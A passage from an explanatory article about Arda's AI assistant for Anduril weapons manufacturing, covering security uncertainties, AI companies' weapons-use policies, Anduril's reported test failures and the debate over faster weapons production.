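The requirements are especially hard on small suppliers, which might benefit most from faster planning. NIST, the US standards agency, describes how Nelson Engineering struggled with the staff time and documentation needed to prepare for CMMC and turned to a publicly supported consultancy in Arizona for help. A supplier in that position may be reluctant to add an AI tool that its assessor will also want to examine.

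Very little about Arda's security arrangements is public. Arda doesn't appear to have said where its models run, whether it has a CMMC certification or which of its employees can see customers' files. Its assistant runs inside ArsenalOS, which might keep all weapon data on Anduril's systems or might send it to Arda's servers. Companies often keep security arrangements private, and Anduril has years of experience with these rules, so the lack of public information is not evidence of a problem.

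If Arda trained a model on Anduril's missile plans and then used it for an electronics manufacturer with foreign employees, the model might reproduce parts of those plans. Arda could prevent this by keeping a separate model for Anduril or by not training on Anduril's files. It would then lose some of the benefit of having Anduril as a design partner, because corrections by Anduril's engineers would not improve the product for other customers.

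### What AI companies' policies say about weapons

AI companies' published usage policies differ considerably and change often. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits using its services to develop, procure or use weapons, and explicitly includes conventional ones. Anthropic's September 2025 policy prohibits using its models to produce, modify or design weapons. In 2024, Anthropic had loosened some rules for selected government customers but kept its restrictions on designing and using weapons.

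Other companies have moved toward allowing military work. In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles to drop a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, although the principles govern Google's own conduct, not its customers'. Meta's policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, prohibits military uses and activities subject to ITAR. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, and named Anduril among its partners.

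Read literally, a ban on producing weapons would cover instructions for assembling a missile. But AI companies can agree on different terms with particular customers, so their general policies don't reliably show what a defense company may do under its own contract. For example, when OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril in December 2024 to improve defenses against drones, its general policy already banned users from developing weapons.

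Arda uses some frontier models, according to UA.News, but hasn't named them. It also hasn't said whether it uses them for weapons or only for other work, such as writing its own software. Without those facts and the contracts, outsiders can't tell which policies apply or whether Arda complies with them.

### Anduril's test failures

In November 2025, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal reported a series of failures in tests of Anduril's products. None of the reports links a failure to Arda's software, but Anduril's reply is relevant because it describes how much failure the company thinks fast development should involve.

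In separate tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, one Altius drone fell 2.4 kilometers to the ground and another spiraled and crashed, according to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) took its title from Anduril's response. According to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, the Journal found that more than a dozen drone boats stopped during an exercise in May, a mechanical problem damaged a Fury's engine in August, and an interceptor crash the same month started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

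Anduril said that these incidents were a tiny fraction of the thousands of tests that more than 200 of its engineers carry out each year. For example, it said it paused an Altius trial after finding a software fault in the launch tube, fixed the fault, and flew the drone two days later. A spokesperson told Reuters that the Altius incidents were isolated and that the drone had logged more than 2,000 hours, but gave no success rate, as DroneXL (2025) noted. Schimpf told Albergotti (2025) in *Anduril CEO* that established contractors were trying to knock Anduril down and would "fight dirty".

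The reply is convincing for prototypes, since a company that never crashes one is probably testing too gently. It is less convincing for weapons already in use. Reuters also reported that Anduril's drones had made little difference in Ukraine. Anduril acknowledges that its Altius and Ghost drones struggled against jamming early in the war and says it redesigned Ghost as a result.

Engineers can also learn from failures only if they have time to study them. WIRED's *Anduril Wants to Own the Future of War Tech*, an investigation based on interviews with 37 current and former employees and contractors, describes a period when the Altius team sometimes ran a test before anyone had processed the data from the last one. Some Altius wings were misaligned or malfunctioned after assembly, which three people blamed on complex designs, and the team inspected or tested every drone individually. Anduril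 declined to answer the individual claims, but said that some were inaccurate or misleading and that WIRED had relied heavily on former employees.

The failures continued after 2025. A rocket motor exploded on a test stand in Mississippi, injuring no one, according to *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site* (Popa, 2026). Anduril called the explosion routine, while insiders said the schedule was slipping.

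"Fail fast" is a poor rule for work instructions once production has started. When a prototype crashes, engineers expect to change the design anyway. But if the instructions for a finished design give the wrong torque, the earlier test results are misleading, because the units that passed had properly tightened screws.

### The disagreement over building weapons faster

Even an assistant that never made a mistake would raise the question of whether anyone should speed up weapons production. Brose argues that the United States can deter a war with a great power only if its industry can produce far more weapons than it does now. Madeline Hart, who wrote a book on defense production with Palantir's chief technology officer, also argues for speed. She defends testing weapons until they fail because an explosion on a test range is better than one on the battlefield, and credits this approach with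 helping America build better weapons faster than the Soviet Union. William Hartung and Ben Freeman argue instead in *The Trillion Dollar War Machine* (2025) that runaway military spending drives the country into foreign wars. The political theorist Elke Schwarz worries more about the companies, and argues that venture capital leads military affairs to favor speed and scale over caution. Much of the dispute is about how governments would respond to faster weapons production. Brose's argument is strong if China would be less likely to attack Taiwan because America could replace its missiles quickly. But faster production could leave everyone less safe if China built more missiles too, or if full stockpiles made American leaders readier to start wars. People who agree about all of this can still disagree about whether they would be willing to do the work themselves.
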